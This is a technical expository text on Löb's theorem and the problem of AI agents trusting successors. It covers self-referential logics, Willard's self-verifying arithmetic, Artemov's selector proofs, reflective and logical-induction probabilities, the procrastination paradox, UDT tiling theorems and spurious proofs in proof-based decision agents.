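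Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if he believes Bp → p for every p. Even a conceited reasoner of type 1 forms a false belief when a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." He reasons that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would come to believe that the native is a knight. Since he assumes he is never wrong, he infers that the native would then be a knight after all. He therefore concludes that the native is a knight, but his believing this makes the statement false and the native a knave. The argument uses none of the three derivability conditions.

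In another puzzle, a professor tells a student that God exists if and only if the student will never believe that God exists. If the student is of type 4 and believes the professor, he can't believe in his own consistency without becoming inconsistent. Smullyan points out that the student can avoid this by not believing the professor. PA has no such escape, because it proves the corresponding equivalence.

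PA resembles a stable reasoner, one who believes p whenever he believes that he believes p. *Forever Undecided* shows that if such a reasoner is consistent and his beliefs about belief follow GL, he can never decide whether he is consistent. If he believed he was consistent, he would be inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. If he believed he was inconsistent, he would believe B⊥, and because he is stable he would then believe ⊥.

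### Giving up positive introspection

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* adopts Smullyan's reading and keeps the self-referential sentences, because people can plainly reason about them. That leaves the derivability conditions to change. Philosophers know D3 as positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows p knows that they know it. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, assumes it as an axiom. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, instead assumes negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, where K stands for "knows". Together with the truth axiom Kp → p, this implies positive introspection.

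KD45, the standard logic of belief, has positive introspection and a consistency axiom, ¬B⊥. Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. The consistency axiom is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, so D1 gives B(B⊥ → ⊥). Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, which contradicts the axiom.

One could drop the truth axiom for knowledge and keep introspection. Ahrenbach leaves that option for others, because nearly all philosophers hold that one can know only what is true. He drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, and negative introspection too where it would bring the positive kind back. His two logics have these assumptions in common:

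- D2 for both K and B
- Kp → p (what one knows is true)
- Bp → ¬B¬p (one doesn't believe both p and its negation)
- Kp → Bp (one believes what one knows)
- a rule that puts K in front of any theorem, which is D1

Each logic has one more axiom, which limits what an agent may believe. The first has Reasonable Belief, Bp → ¬B¬Kp, which says that someone who believes p doesn't believe that they fail to know p. The second has the weaker Supported Belief, Bp → ¬K¬Kp, which says that they don't *know* that they fail to know p. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom Bp → BKp, under which people take all their beliefs to be knowledge. Since knowledge implies belief, that axiom would give Bp → BBp and restore D3.

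Without D3, line 7 of the proof of Löb's theorem is missing. In the example of the baths, the visitor can no longer argue in step 1 that if he believed k, he would also believe Bk. (Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence, so it still holds in both logics.)

Losing D3 also limits what an agent can conclude about a successor. A parent that knows its successor is consistent can normally trust it about goals such as "the tank never overflows". This trust relies on the principle that whenever a mechanical check succeeds, the theory proves that it does. If a program generates the agent's beliefs, "the agent believes p" is also a claim that some mechanical check succeeds, so D3 is a special case of the principle. An agent without D3 therefore can't have the general principle. It can still believe that its successor is consistent, but it needs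 a separate assumption about tanks to draw conclusions about the tank from that.

There is a worse problem with knowledge. Let δ be the sentence "nobody knows δ", or for a single agent, δ ↔ ¬Kδ.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ ¬Kδ | the self-referential sentence |
| 2 | Kδ → δ | truth axiom |
| 3 | ¬Kδ | by lines 1 and 2, Kδ would imply ¬Kδ |
| 4 | δ | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Kδ | D1 applied to line 4 |

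Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. This is the conceited reasoner's argument with D1 added, and it doesn't use introspection. Both of Ahrenbach's logics contain the truth axiom and D1, so adding δ makes them inconsistent, even though Löb's theorem isn't derivable in them. His soundness and completeness proofs still hold for the logics without sentences like δ.

AI researchers knew about the difficulty long before this. Results by Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason had led them to abandon theories in which "knows" is an ordinary predicate of sentences and use modal logic instead. *Languages with self-reference II* (Perlis, 1988) showed that modal logics are no safer once they have the same means of self-reference.

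The self-referential sentence δ causes less trouble for belief than for knowledge. Suppose a model has two worlds, each accessible only from the other, and δ is true at one and false at the other. Then δ ↔ ¬Bδ is true at both, D1 and D2 hold, and the agent has no contradictory beliefs at either world. So this particular sentence is no obstacle to an agent that believes in its own consistency and lacks D3. But the parent wants the truth axiom, which would supply line 3 of its argument. No consistent logic with D1 and free self-reference can include that axiom.

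### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Dropping D3 from a list of axioms doesn't show what kind of arithmetic would fail the derivability conditions, but the computer scientist Dan Willard found examples. His self-verifying theories prove their own consistency, and they are consistent if ordinary arithmetic is. They replace addition and multiplication with subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the starting number. Such a theory can still express "x times y is z" by saying that z divided by y is x. But it can't prove that multiplication is total, meaning that such a z exists for every x and y. Some of the theories can't prove that addition is total either.

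This blocks Gödel's argument because reasoning about proofs requires large numbers. In an economical coding, joining a proof with number x to a proof with number y gives a proof whose number is roughly x × y. D2 is the claim that the joined proof always exists, and the usual argument for D3 uses numbers that grow faster still. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't establish these claims in general. Willard could therefore add the theory's consistency as an axiom without creating a contradiction. His axiom is about proofs in a format called semantic tableaux, which has no rule for inferring q from p and p → q. Turning an ordinary proof into a tableau can make it enormously longer.

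An agent could probably do much of a valve controller's work with so little arithmetic. All the numbers in its memory are below some fixed limit, and one can add any true statement of the form "every number passes this check" to Willard's theories as an axiom. But the agent would lose general reasoning about growth. It couldn't prove that a program taking n² steps finishes for every n, because it couldn't prove that n² always exists.

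The parent would also have trouble using the consistency it had gained. To infer from the successor's consistency that the tank is safe, the parent must show that if the tank overflowed at time t, there would be a proof that it did. The number that encodes that proof can be far larger than t, so the theory may be unable to show that the proof exists. At best, the parent could conclude that the tank is safe at times that are small compared with some number it already has. The consistency proof also wouldn't reassure anyone who doubted the theory, because it only repeats an axiom.

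### One sentence or infinitely many

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) keeps PA and all three derivability conditions but changes what counts as a proof of consistency. Con(PA) is the single sentence "for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1". One can also state consistency as a schema with one sentence for each number: "0 is not a proof of 0 = 1", "1 is not a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves every sentence of the schema but not Con(PA).

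Artemov argues that the schema is what David Hilbert meant by consistency in the 1920s and that Con(PA) is a stronger claim. In some nonstandard models of PA, Con(PA) is false because an extra element behaves like the number of a proof of 0 = 1. A real proof is a finite list of formulas, and no extra element is the number of one, so Artemov regards these elements as irrelevant to consistency. One can accept this mathematics and still think that Con(PA) expresses consistency. If its variable ranges over the ordinary numbers, as intended, Con(PA) is true exactly when every sentence of the schema is, although the two differ in what PA can prove.

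Nobody can write down an infinite list of proofs, so Artemov replaces it with a selector proof, a finite object with two parts. The notation t:F means "t is the number of a proof of F", which is Prf(t, ⌜F⌝) in the earlier notation.

- The *selector* s is a program that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of the nth sentence, F(n).
- The *verifier* is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds, i.e. a proof of "for every x, s(x):F(x)".

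Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, finds this pattern in Hilbert, who wanted an operation that shows that any given derivation is free of contradictions, and a proof that the operation always works. The paper also gives examples from ordinary mathematics, such as the proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. Given x + 1 and x + 2, the usual formula produces x² + 3x + 2, and a short calculation proves that this equals the product. A general argument shows that this procedure works for every pair of polynomials.

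The simplest selector proof of consistency is for the union of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. A derivation in the union uses only finitely many axioms, so it is a derivation in some PA+n. The consistency of PA+n is one of the union's axioms, which implies that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. The selector only has to find n and write out this argument. The union still can't prove the single sentence that expresses its own consistency.

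For PA, the selector needs a substitute for truth. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but for each n, PA has a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences of complexity at most n. Given a derivation d, the selector proceeds as follows.

1. It finds an n at least as large as the complexity of every formula in d.
2. It proves that the axioms in d satisfy Trₙ.
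3. It proves that the rules of inference preserve Trₙ, so every line of d satisfies it.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 doesn't satisfy Trₙ, so d doesn't end with 0 = 1.

PA can verify that this procedure works for every d. Artemov gets from the verifier to a particular sentence by explicit reflection, the principle t:F → F, which PA proves for every particular t and F. This principle lets a parent act on a finished proof that it has checked. Gödel suggested it in a lecture in 1938, and Artemov and Strassen proved it independently in 1992. For each n, PA proves s(n):F(n) and therefore F(n). PA could already prove F(n), so selector proofs add no theorems.

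### Objections to selector proofs

The disagreement is about how much a selector proof establishes, not about whether Gödel was right. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, explicitly denies casting doubt on his theorems. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the method to set theory and makes a more modest claim for it. He ranks selector proofs as stronger than checking each instance separately but strictly weaker than proving the universal sentence.

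Selectors can also be too easy to find, which is a more damaging problem. Artemov himself describes a contrived selector that takes x and tests whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x isn't, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x is, the selector uses the contradiction to derive "x is not a proof of 0 = 1", since anything follows from a contradiction. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, but the selector would also succeed if PA were inconsistent.

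Artemov therefore requires the selector proof to be a formal version of an informal argument that is convincing in its own right. He replies to critics that the traditional view also depends on informal judgement, because somebody has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that some contrived formula doesn't. That is a fair answer to a logician, but it is less helpful to a machine, which has no procedure for checking whether an informal argument is sound, even though it can check the selector and the verifier.

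The unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows why this matters. The contrived selector works for it, and so does the one based on Trₙ, because the theory proves its false axiom and hence that the axiom satisfies Trₙ. The theory therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also proves that it is inconsistent. Smullyan compares theories of this sort to a cheque marked "payable at some bank" in a world with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses it, but the holder can never prove that the cheque is bad.

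Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each observed in 2019 that PA can't give a selector proof of the consistency of PA+1 or any stronger theory. A parent that uses PA therefore can't establish even this weaker kind of trust in a successor that uses PA+1.

### What a parent can conclude about unseen proofs

Artemov says that his result removes a "long-standing perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. The parent's argument is a good test of this claim. Let A be the statement bᵢ → G, that the successor's action bᵢ leads to the goal. At line 3 the parent needs □A → A, which is equivalent to "for every x, if x:A, then A". The corresponding schema has one sentence for each number n:

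n:A → A.

The parent's theory T proves each of these sentences by checking n, as it does for a finished proof. T can also prove that this method always works, so T has a selector proof of the schema, whose selector is little more than a proof checker.

But the same selector works for every statement A, including 0 = 1. It works when A is "if the successor opens the valve fully, the tank is safe", even if T proves that the tank would flood. So having a selector proof doesn't help the parent decide which successors to approve. The parent needs the single statement about every x, and by Löb's theorem T proves that only if it already proves A. Artemov agrees that selector proofs don't conclude "for every x, F(x)", and stresses this in reply to the objection that they are a disguised form of a stronger rule of inference.

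A designer could add that step as a new rule. If the rule accepts selectors that output PA proofs, it gives the full reflection principle for PA, and the resulting theory contains T₁ from the finite tower. An agent with the rule could approve a successor that uses PA, but not one that uses the rule. If the rule also accepted selectors whose proofs use the rule itself, the theory would have the reflection principle for its own proofs and would be inconsistent.

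Selector proofs therefore don't help the parent approve a successor in advance. Artemov's claim is correct if it means only that a system can verify its "actual derivations", but Weaver's machine could already do that with an ordinary proof checker.

A lemma by Gadsby, which Artemov uses to explain what Gödel's theorem forbids, is more useful to the parent. Suppose that all the proofs a selector outputs use axioms from one finite list W of PA's axioms. PA proves the reflection principle for any such W, which lets us convert the selector proof into a PA proof of the universal sentence. (This is why a selector proof of PA's own consistency has to use more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex.) A parent that uses all of PA can therefore approve a successor that uses only W, in one general statement and without seeing any of its proofs. A valve controller may never need more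 than a few induction axioms, so this restriction could limit it very little. But W can't prove its own reflection principle, so a successor that wants to build another agent has to choose a still weaker theory for it, and the descent through the tower continues below PA.

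## Replacing proof with probability

A parent may not need a proof that its successor's conclusions are true. It could act when it assigns probability 0.99 to the tank being safe, and trust a successor if it would find highly probable whatever the successor finds highly probable. Line 3 of the parent's argument then becomes a claim about probabilities. An agent can trust probabilities like its own to a much greater extent than proofs like its own, but the button problem recurs.

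### A probability that describes itself

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász added a symbol for the agent's own probabilities to a theory's language. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth.

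P(φ) is the probability that the agent gives to the sentence φ. The agent's probabilities are coherent if every theorem of the base theory gets 1, every contradiction gets 0, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ. Inside the language, P(⌜φ⌝) is a term for the same number. The reflection schema connects the two. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

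So if the agent gives φ a probability of 0.6, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and between 0.5999 and 0.6001, but the schema never makes the agent certain that the probability is exactly 0.6.

That small gap keeps the liar sentence from producing a contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to the claim that G has probability below 0.7, i.e. G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.7.

- If P(G) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 0.7. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
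- If P(G) were 0.8, the agent would be certain that P(⌜G⌝) > 0.7. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.7, the agent is certain only that the value lies in every open interval around 0.7. It can give probability 0.7 to "the value is just below 0.7" and 0.3 to "it isn't", which agrees with P(G) = 0.7.

With ≤ in place of < throughout, we could set a = b = 0.7. The agent would then be certain that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.7, so G would get probability 0, and the third case would fail as well. A comment on *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* quotes an even worse version, with ≤ only in the condition. If P(φ) = 0.7, setting a = b = 0.7 in that version requires the agent to be certain that P(⌜φ⌝) lies strictly between 0.7 and 0.7.

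The gap also explains why Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose we read □φ as "P(φ) = 1". Then D1 fails. For the sentence G′ ↔ P(⌜G′⌝) < 1, the same reasoning gives P(G′) = 1, so the agent is certain of G′ and also certain that its probability for G′ is below 1. If we read □φ as "P(φ) > 0.9" instead, D2 fails, because giving 0.91 to both p and p → q guarantees only 0.82 for q. (Payor's lemma does have a probabilistic version, which matters for programs that read each other's code.)

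Catrin Campbell-Moore avoids the liar paradox differently in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. Her construction gives some self-referential sentences only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

### Why such probabilities exist

The existence proof looks for an assignment of probabilities that describes itself correctly.

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments. A mixture of two coherent assignments is coherent, and so is a limit of coherent assignments.
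2. For each assignment P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that describe P correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b.
3. F(P) is never empty. We can interpret the symbol by P's actual values, then give 1 to the sentences that are true on this interpretation and 0 to the rest. Mixtures of members of F(P) also belong to F(P).
4. Suppose a sequence of assignments approaches P, and a correct description of each one approaches P′. Then P′ describes P correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so do the values late in the sequence, and certainty about them carries over to the limit.
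5. Under these conditions, an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, gives an assignment P that belongs to F(P). This P describes itself correctly.

Step 4 needs the open interval. The values 0.69, 0.699, 0.6999 and so on are all below 0.7, but their limit isn't.

The proof gives no way to calculate P, and no program can do it. A program that approximated P closely enough could sort all sentences into "high" and "low", putting every theorem in the high group and every refutable sentence in the low group. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the program puts D in the low group". If the program puts D in the low group, arithmetic proves this by calculation, so D is a theorem in the wrong group. If the program puts D in the high group, arithmetic refutes D, so D is again in the wrong group.

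*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the agent must give probability 0 to the general statement C, "P is coherent and satisfies the reflection schema for all φ, a and b", even though C is true. Assuming C, the agent can work through the three cases above and conclude that P(⌜G⌝) is exactly 0.7, which makes the liar sentence G false. C therefore implies ¬G, so P(C) is at most P(¬G), which is 0.3. If we replace 0.7 with 0.99 in the liar sentence, P(C) is at most 0.01. The same argument works for every threshold below 1, so P(C) is 0.

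This is worse than PA's mere inability to prove its own consistency. A parent with these probabilities can use the schema one sentence at a time, but it can't use C as a premise for reasoning about everything a successor with the same probabilities might come to believe.

### The button again

Fallenstein's *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) shows that agents using this schema can still put a task off forever. Suppose all the button agents use the same P. On day t, the agent waits if P assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to Wₜ, the statement "someone presses the button after day t". Otherwise, it presses the button.

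1. Suppose P(Wₜ) < 0.99 for some day t.
2. A press after day t + 1 is also a press after day t, so P(Wₜ₊₁) < 0.99 too.
3. By the schema, P gives probability 1 to "P(⌜Wₜ₊₁⌝) < 0.99". That is the condition under which the agent on day t + 1 presses.
4. So P(Wₜ) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

Every Wₜ therefore has a probability of at least 0.99, and all the agents wait. Nobody presses, so every Wₜ is false. Raising the threshold to 1 doesn't help, because the four steps work for that threshold too.

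The base theory can be true even though P's belief is false, because the error comes from how P spreads its probability over the days. For each ordinary day, P can assign probability 1 to nobody pressing on that day, and still assign probability 1 to someone pressing on some day, as in the nonstandard models behind the purely logical paradox. Coherence rules this out only for a finite number of days. If there is a last day, the agent on that day presses because nobody can press after it.

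For tiling, the schema errs in the opposite direction from ordinary proof, because these agents trust each other enough to leave the button unpressed. The schema might still work for tasks with deadlines, but an agent that can't compute P would need to approximate it.

### Logical induction

Coherent probabilities also require the agent to recognise every theorem, however long its proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for an agent that learns theorems gradually. The algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises these assignments at each time step.

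The definition uses a market. A deductive process lists theorems of PA, a few more each day. Pₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day n, and also the price that day of a share that pays 1 if φ is true. A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders. It must write out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices.

To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market. Prices that meet this criterion form a logical inductor.

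Suppose "the half-open valve is safe in case n" is a theorem for every n, but the proofs take a long time to appear. If the price of these sentences stayed at 0.6, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain 0.4, and buy another. To meet the criterion, the inductor must raise their prices towards 1 before the proofs appear. The algorithm does this by simulating a growing list of traders and looking each day for prices at which their combined orders make almost no profit. It is computable but far too slow to use.

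Because a logical inductor learns from patterns, it can believe things about PA that PA can't prove in general. For any computable limit f(n), it becomes confident by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as trusting the deductive process in a weaker, finitary sense. The probability the inductor assigns to Con(PA) itself converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

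### Deferring to one's later probabilities

A reasoner that expects to change its mind in a particular direction should change it now. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this principle. The probability Pₙ(φ) that an inductor assigns to φ on day n is approximately its day-n expectation of P_f(n)(φ), the probability it will assign to φ on a later day f(n).

An agent can satisfy the principle about averages and still not trust its later probabilities. Let φ be "the half-open valve is safe", and suppose that the agent gives φ a probability of 0.5 today and expects to give it either 0.9 or 0.1 later, with equal chances. The average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, as the principle requires. But the agent might also believe that φ is true exactly when its later probability is 0.1. It would then expect further thinking to move its probability in the wrong direction every time.

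The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* excludes this:

Eₙ(𝟙(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)).

- Eₙ is the expected value according to the inductor on day n.
- 𝟙(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise.
- Ind is a weight with a margin δₙ. It is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by δₙ or more, and rises in a straight line in between.
- ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to 0 as n grows.

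The theorem holds when a program can efficiently list the sentences φₙ and the margins δₙ. The thresholds pₙ may depend on the market's prices. If we divide both sides by the expected weight (when it isn't close to 0), we find that the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ exceeding p, is at least about p.

For example, let p be 0.8 and the margin 0.05, and suppose today's inductor foresees three cases.

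| Later probability of φ | Chance of this case today | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected weight is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464. If the inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on each case, equals its later probability in that case, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.82, or about 0.541, and the inequality holds. Today's probability for φ, given that the later probability is high under this weighting, is 0.541 / 0.58, or about 0.93. Today's overall probability for φ is 0.759, the average of the later probabilities. None of this requires the inductor to predict which case will occur or what reasoning will lead to it.

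Now suppose the inductor did not trust its later beliefs and gave φ a probability of only 0.6 in the first case. The left-hand side would fall to about 0.366. A trader could then buy an asset that pays the weight if φ is true for 0.366, and sell an asset that pays 0.8 times the weight regardless for 0.464. On day f(n) the weight is known. If it is 0, both assets are worthless. Otherwise, φ's price is above 0.8, so the trader can sell the first asset, which is now a fraction of a share in φ, for enough to cover what it owes on the second. The trader keeps a profit of about 0.098, and could repeat the trade forever if the inductor kept making the same mistake.

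The weight is gradual because of liar sentences. Let L be equivalent to "the probability of L on day f(n) is at most 0.8". If the later probability is above 0.8, L is false, so a theorem with a sharp cut-off would also be false. But the later probability of L approaches 0.8 as n grows. A value of 0.801 gets a weight of only 0.02, and the disagreement disappears in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes this as giving the inductor access to its future beliefs with limited precision.

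### Trusting beliefs is not trusting actions

The self-trust theorem compares an inductor's current prices with its own later prices. It doesn't cover a successor that runs a different program, and it gives no date by which today's inductor becomes reliable. It also doesn't show that the agent will act well on its later beliefs.

Suppose the button agents use a logical inductor, and the agent on day t waits if Pₜ(Wₜ) > 0.99. If agents pressed on infinitely many days, every Wₜ would be true, and PA could prove each one by simulating the agents until the next press. Logical inductors learn such sequences of theorems, so Pₜ(Wₜ) would approach 1. From some day on, every agent would wait, contradicting the assumption. So the agents press on only finitely many days, perhaps none. After the last press, if there is one, every agent is more than 99% confident of a false statement.

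The self-trust theorem holds throughout. Each agent expects its successors to be confident that someone will press the button, and they are. Trading doesn't correct this confidence because someone could always press the button later, so a trader who bets against Wₜ can never collect.

Reflective oracles show the same gap between prediction and good behaviour. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above 0.7?", even about programs that consult the same oracle, so an agent with such an oracle can predict itself. If the probability is exactly 0.7, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it handle programs designed to do the opposite of what it predicts.

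*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* defines Aᵢ as the button agent on day i, and Bᵢ as a program that outputs 1 if someone presses on day i or later. If the oracle gave Bᵢ a probability below 1 of outputting 1, the same would hold for Bᵢ₊₁. Then Aᵢ would press, and Bᵢ would output 1 with certainty, contradicting the assumption. So the oracle must predict a press, but no agent has to press. This kind of self-prediction also leaves out the hard part of Vingean reflection, which is reasoning about a successor that can work out more than its parent can, because here parent and successor consult the same oracle.

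### Tiling results for expected-utility agents

The 2025 results by Demski and colleagues are directly about the choices of agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. The tiling theorem is much easier to prove for one of the theory's two versions than for the other.

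UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every response and no agent has to trust another.

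UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time while uncertain about its other responses, so its situation is closer to that of a parent and its successor. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability 0.2, the expected value of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2 and that of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4. It therefore presses red, although always pressing green would earn $10, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

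One of their theorems for UDT 1.0 assumes such cases away. Their more developed theorem instead makes five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a response by modification is worth as much as having that response anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions it will choose.
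- The best later action stays the best when the agent also takes into account its best choice now.
- The agent expects to do at least as well by following its own later calculation as by fixing the best later action in advance.

These assumptions imply that no self-modifying action looks better to the agent than the best ordinary one. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent values a quarter-open valve at 0.7 and a half-open valve at 0.6, but hasn't finished the calculation that compares them. It thinks each setting is equally likely to come out ahead, and learning the result would tell it nothing else about the tank. It then values its own later choice at (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65, so rewriting itself to always choose the quarter-open setting looks better, at 0.7. The assumption excludes this agent, though an agent with limited computing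 time will often be in the same position.

Demski and colleagues call these theorems mathematical sketches, and their claims about realistic agents are conjecture. They would like to run UDT on a logical inductor, but the combination has two problems. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. UDT also needs probabilities for everything the agent might observe, which here includes the inductor's own future price lists. On any given day, a sentence describing such a list is far longer than those the inductor prices properly.

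In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed setting the probabilities of these long sentences so that each day's change in prices looks like an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list. Today's probability for φ must then equal the average of its probabilities under tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is. This condition is too weak on its own, because an inductor could meet it by assigning probability 1 to prices never changing. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would yield a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power.

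Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* describes *Communication & Trust*, a 2025 follow-up paper, as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the follow-up, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski is still choosing the next theorem to attempt. He considers requiring an agent's probabilities to match how often things happen in the decision problem it faces, but notes that real agents can be badly mistaken and that a theory of learning would have to replace this requirement.

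*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to have taken that step. Its first result is that if an agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, no modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. In the valve example, ε is 0.05, exactly the advantage that rewriting seemed to have. The paper then argues that for a suitable learning agent, the average error over all rounds tends to 0. This requires either further conditions on how the agent's choices affect one another or an obligation to explore. For a valve controller, exploring could mean trying settings it has no reason to think safe.

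Even if the proof is right, an average error that tends to 0 is a weak guarantee for self-modification. An agent that made an error of 0.05 on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have made eleven errors by round 1,024, an average of about 0.0005 per round. The average tends to 0 although the errors never stop, and the agent might prefer to rewrite itself on any of those rounds. Demski and colleagues had already observed that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

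## Choosing an action from proofs about one's own choice

Löb's theorem can cause problems for an agent even if it doesn't build a successor. Suppose the agent compares its options by proving sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u". The agent is a program, so PA can prove things about which action it takes. If PA proves that the agent won't take a, then PA also proves "if I take a, I get u" for every u, because an implication with a false condition is true.

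Such agents are attractive despite this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a proof-based version of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the paper's blackmail example, a researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. The researcher's prediction depends on the same program as the agent's choice, so PA proves "if the agent refuses, it loses nothing", and the agent refuses. The proof search finds the agent's copies in the world, so nobody has to tell the agent where they are.

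### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong in a much simpler case. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility U is the amount it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(I take 5 → U = x) and (I take 10 → U = y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, since there seems to be no way to prove that the $5 is worth more.

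Let S be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □S → the agent takes 5 | the search finds a proof with x greater than y |
| 2 | the agent takes 5 → U = 5 | U is the amount taken |
| 3 | the agent takes 5 → (it takes 10 → U = 0) | it takes only one bill, so "it takes 10" is false |
| 4 | □S → S | lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | S | Löb's theorem |

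The agent finds the proof of S and takes the $5. This proof is spurious. It shows that taking the $10 has a bad result, but only because finding it leads the agent to take the $5 instead. PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 10. The two theorems don't conflict, because the agent never takes the $10.

Checking the proof line by line protected a parent that acted on its successor's finished proofs, but it doesn't help here because the proof is valid and S is true.

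We can get the same answer from GL. Let f be "the agent takes the $5". If f is true, so is S. If f is false, the agent takes the $10 and gets 10, so S is false. S is therefore equivalent to f. The other sentences with x greater than y contradict the payout rule whichever bill the agent takes, so they make no difference. If the search covers all proofs, the agent's rule is then

f ↔ □f,

which is Henkin's equation. Its solution is ⊤, so the agent takes the $5.

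### What the result depends on

The agent above treats its two actions differently, since it takes the $5 if it finds the required proof and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions yield, then takes the action that the proof shows is better. Its choice depends on the search order. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof of what the actions yield is very short.

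That protection disappears when the genuine proof gets longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* gives a construction in which action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is a valid proof that some action is best. The program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent takes action 1. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before yielding the 10. A genuine proof has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't, so it stays about as short as before. A designer might reasonably tell the agent to try short proofs first, but here that would make things worse. If the long calculation led to a yield of 0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

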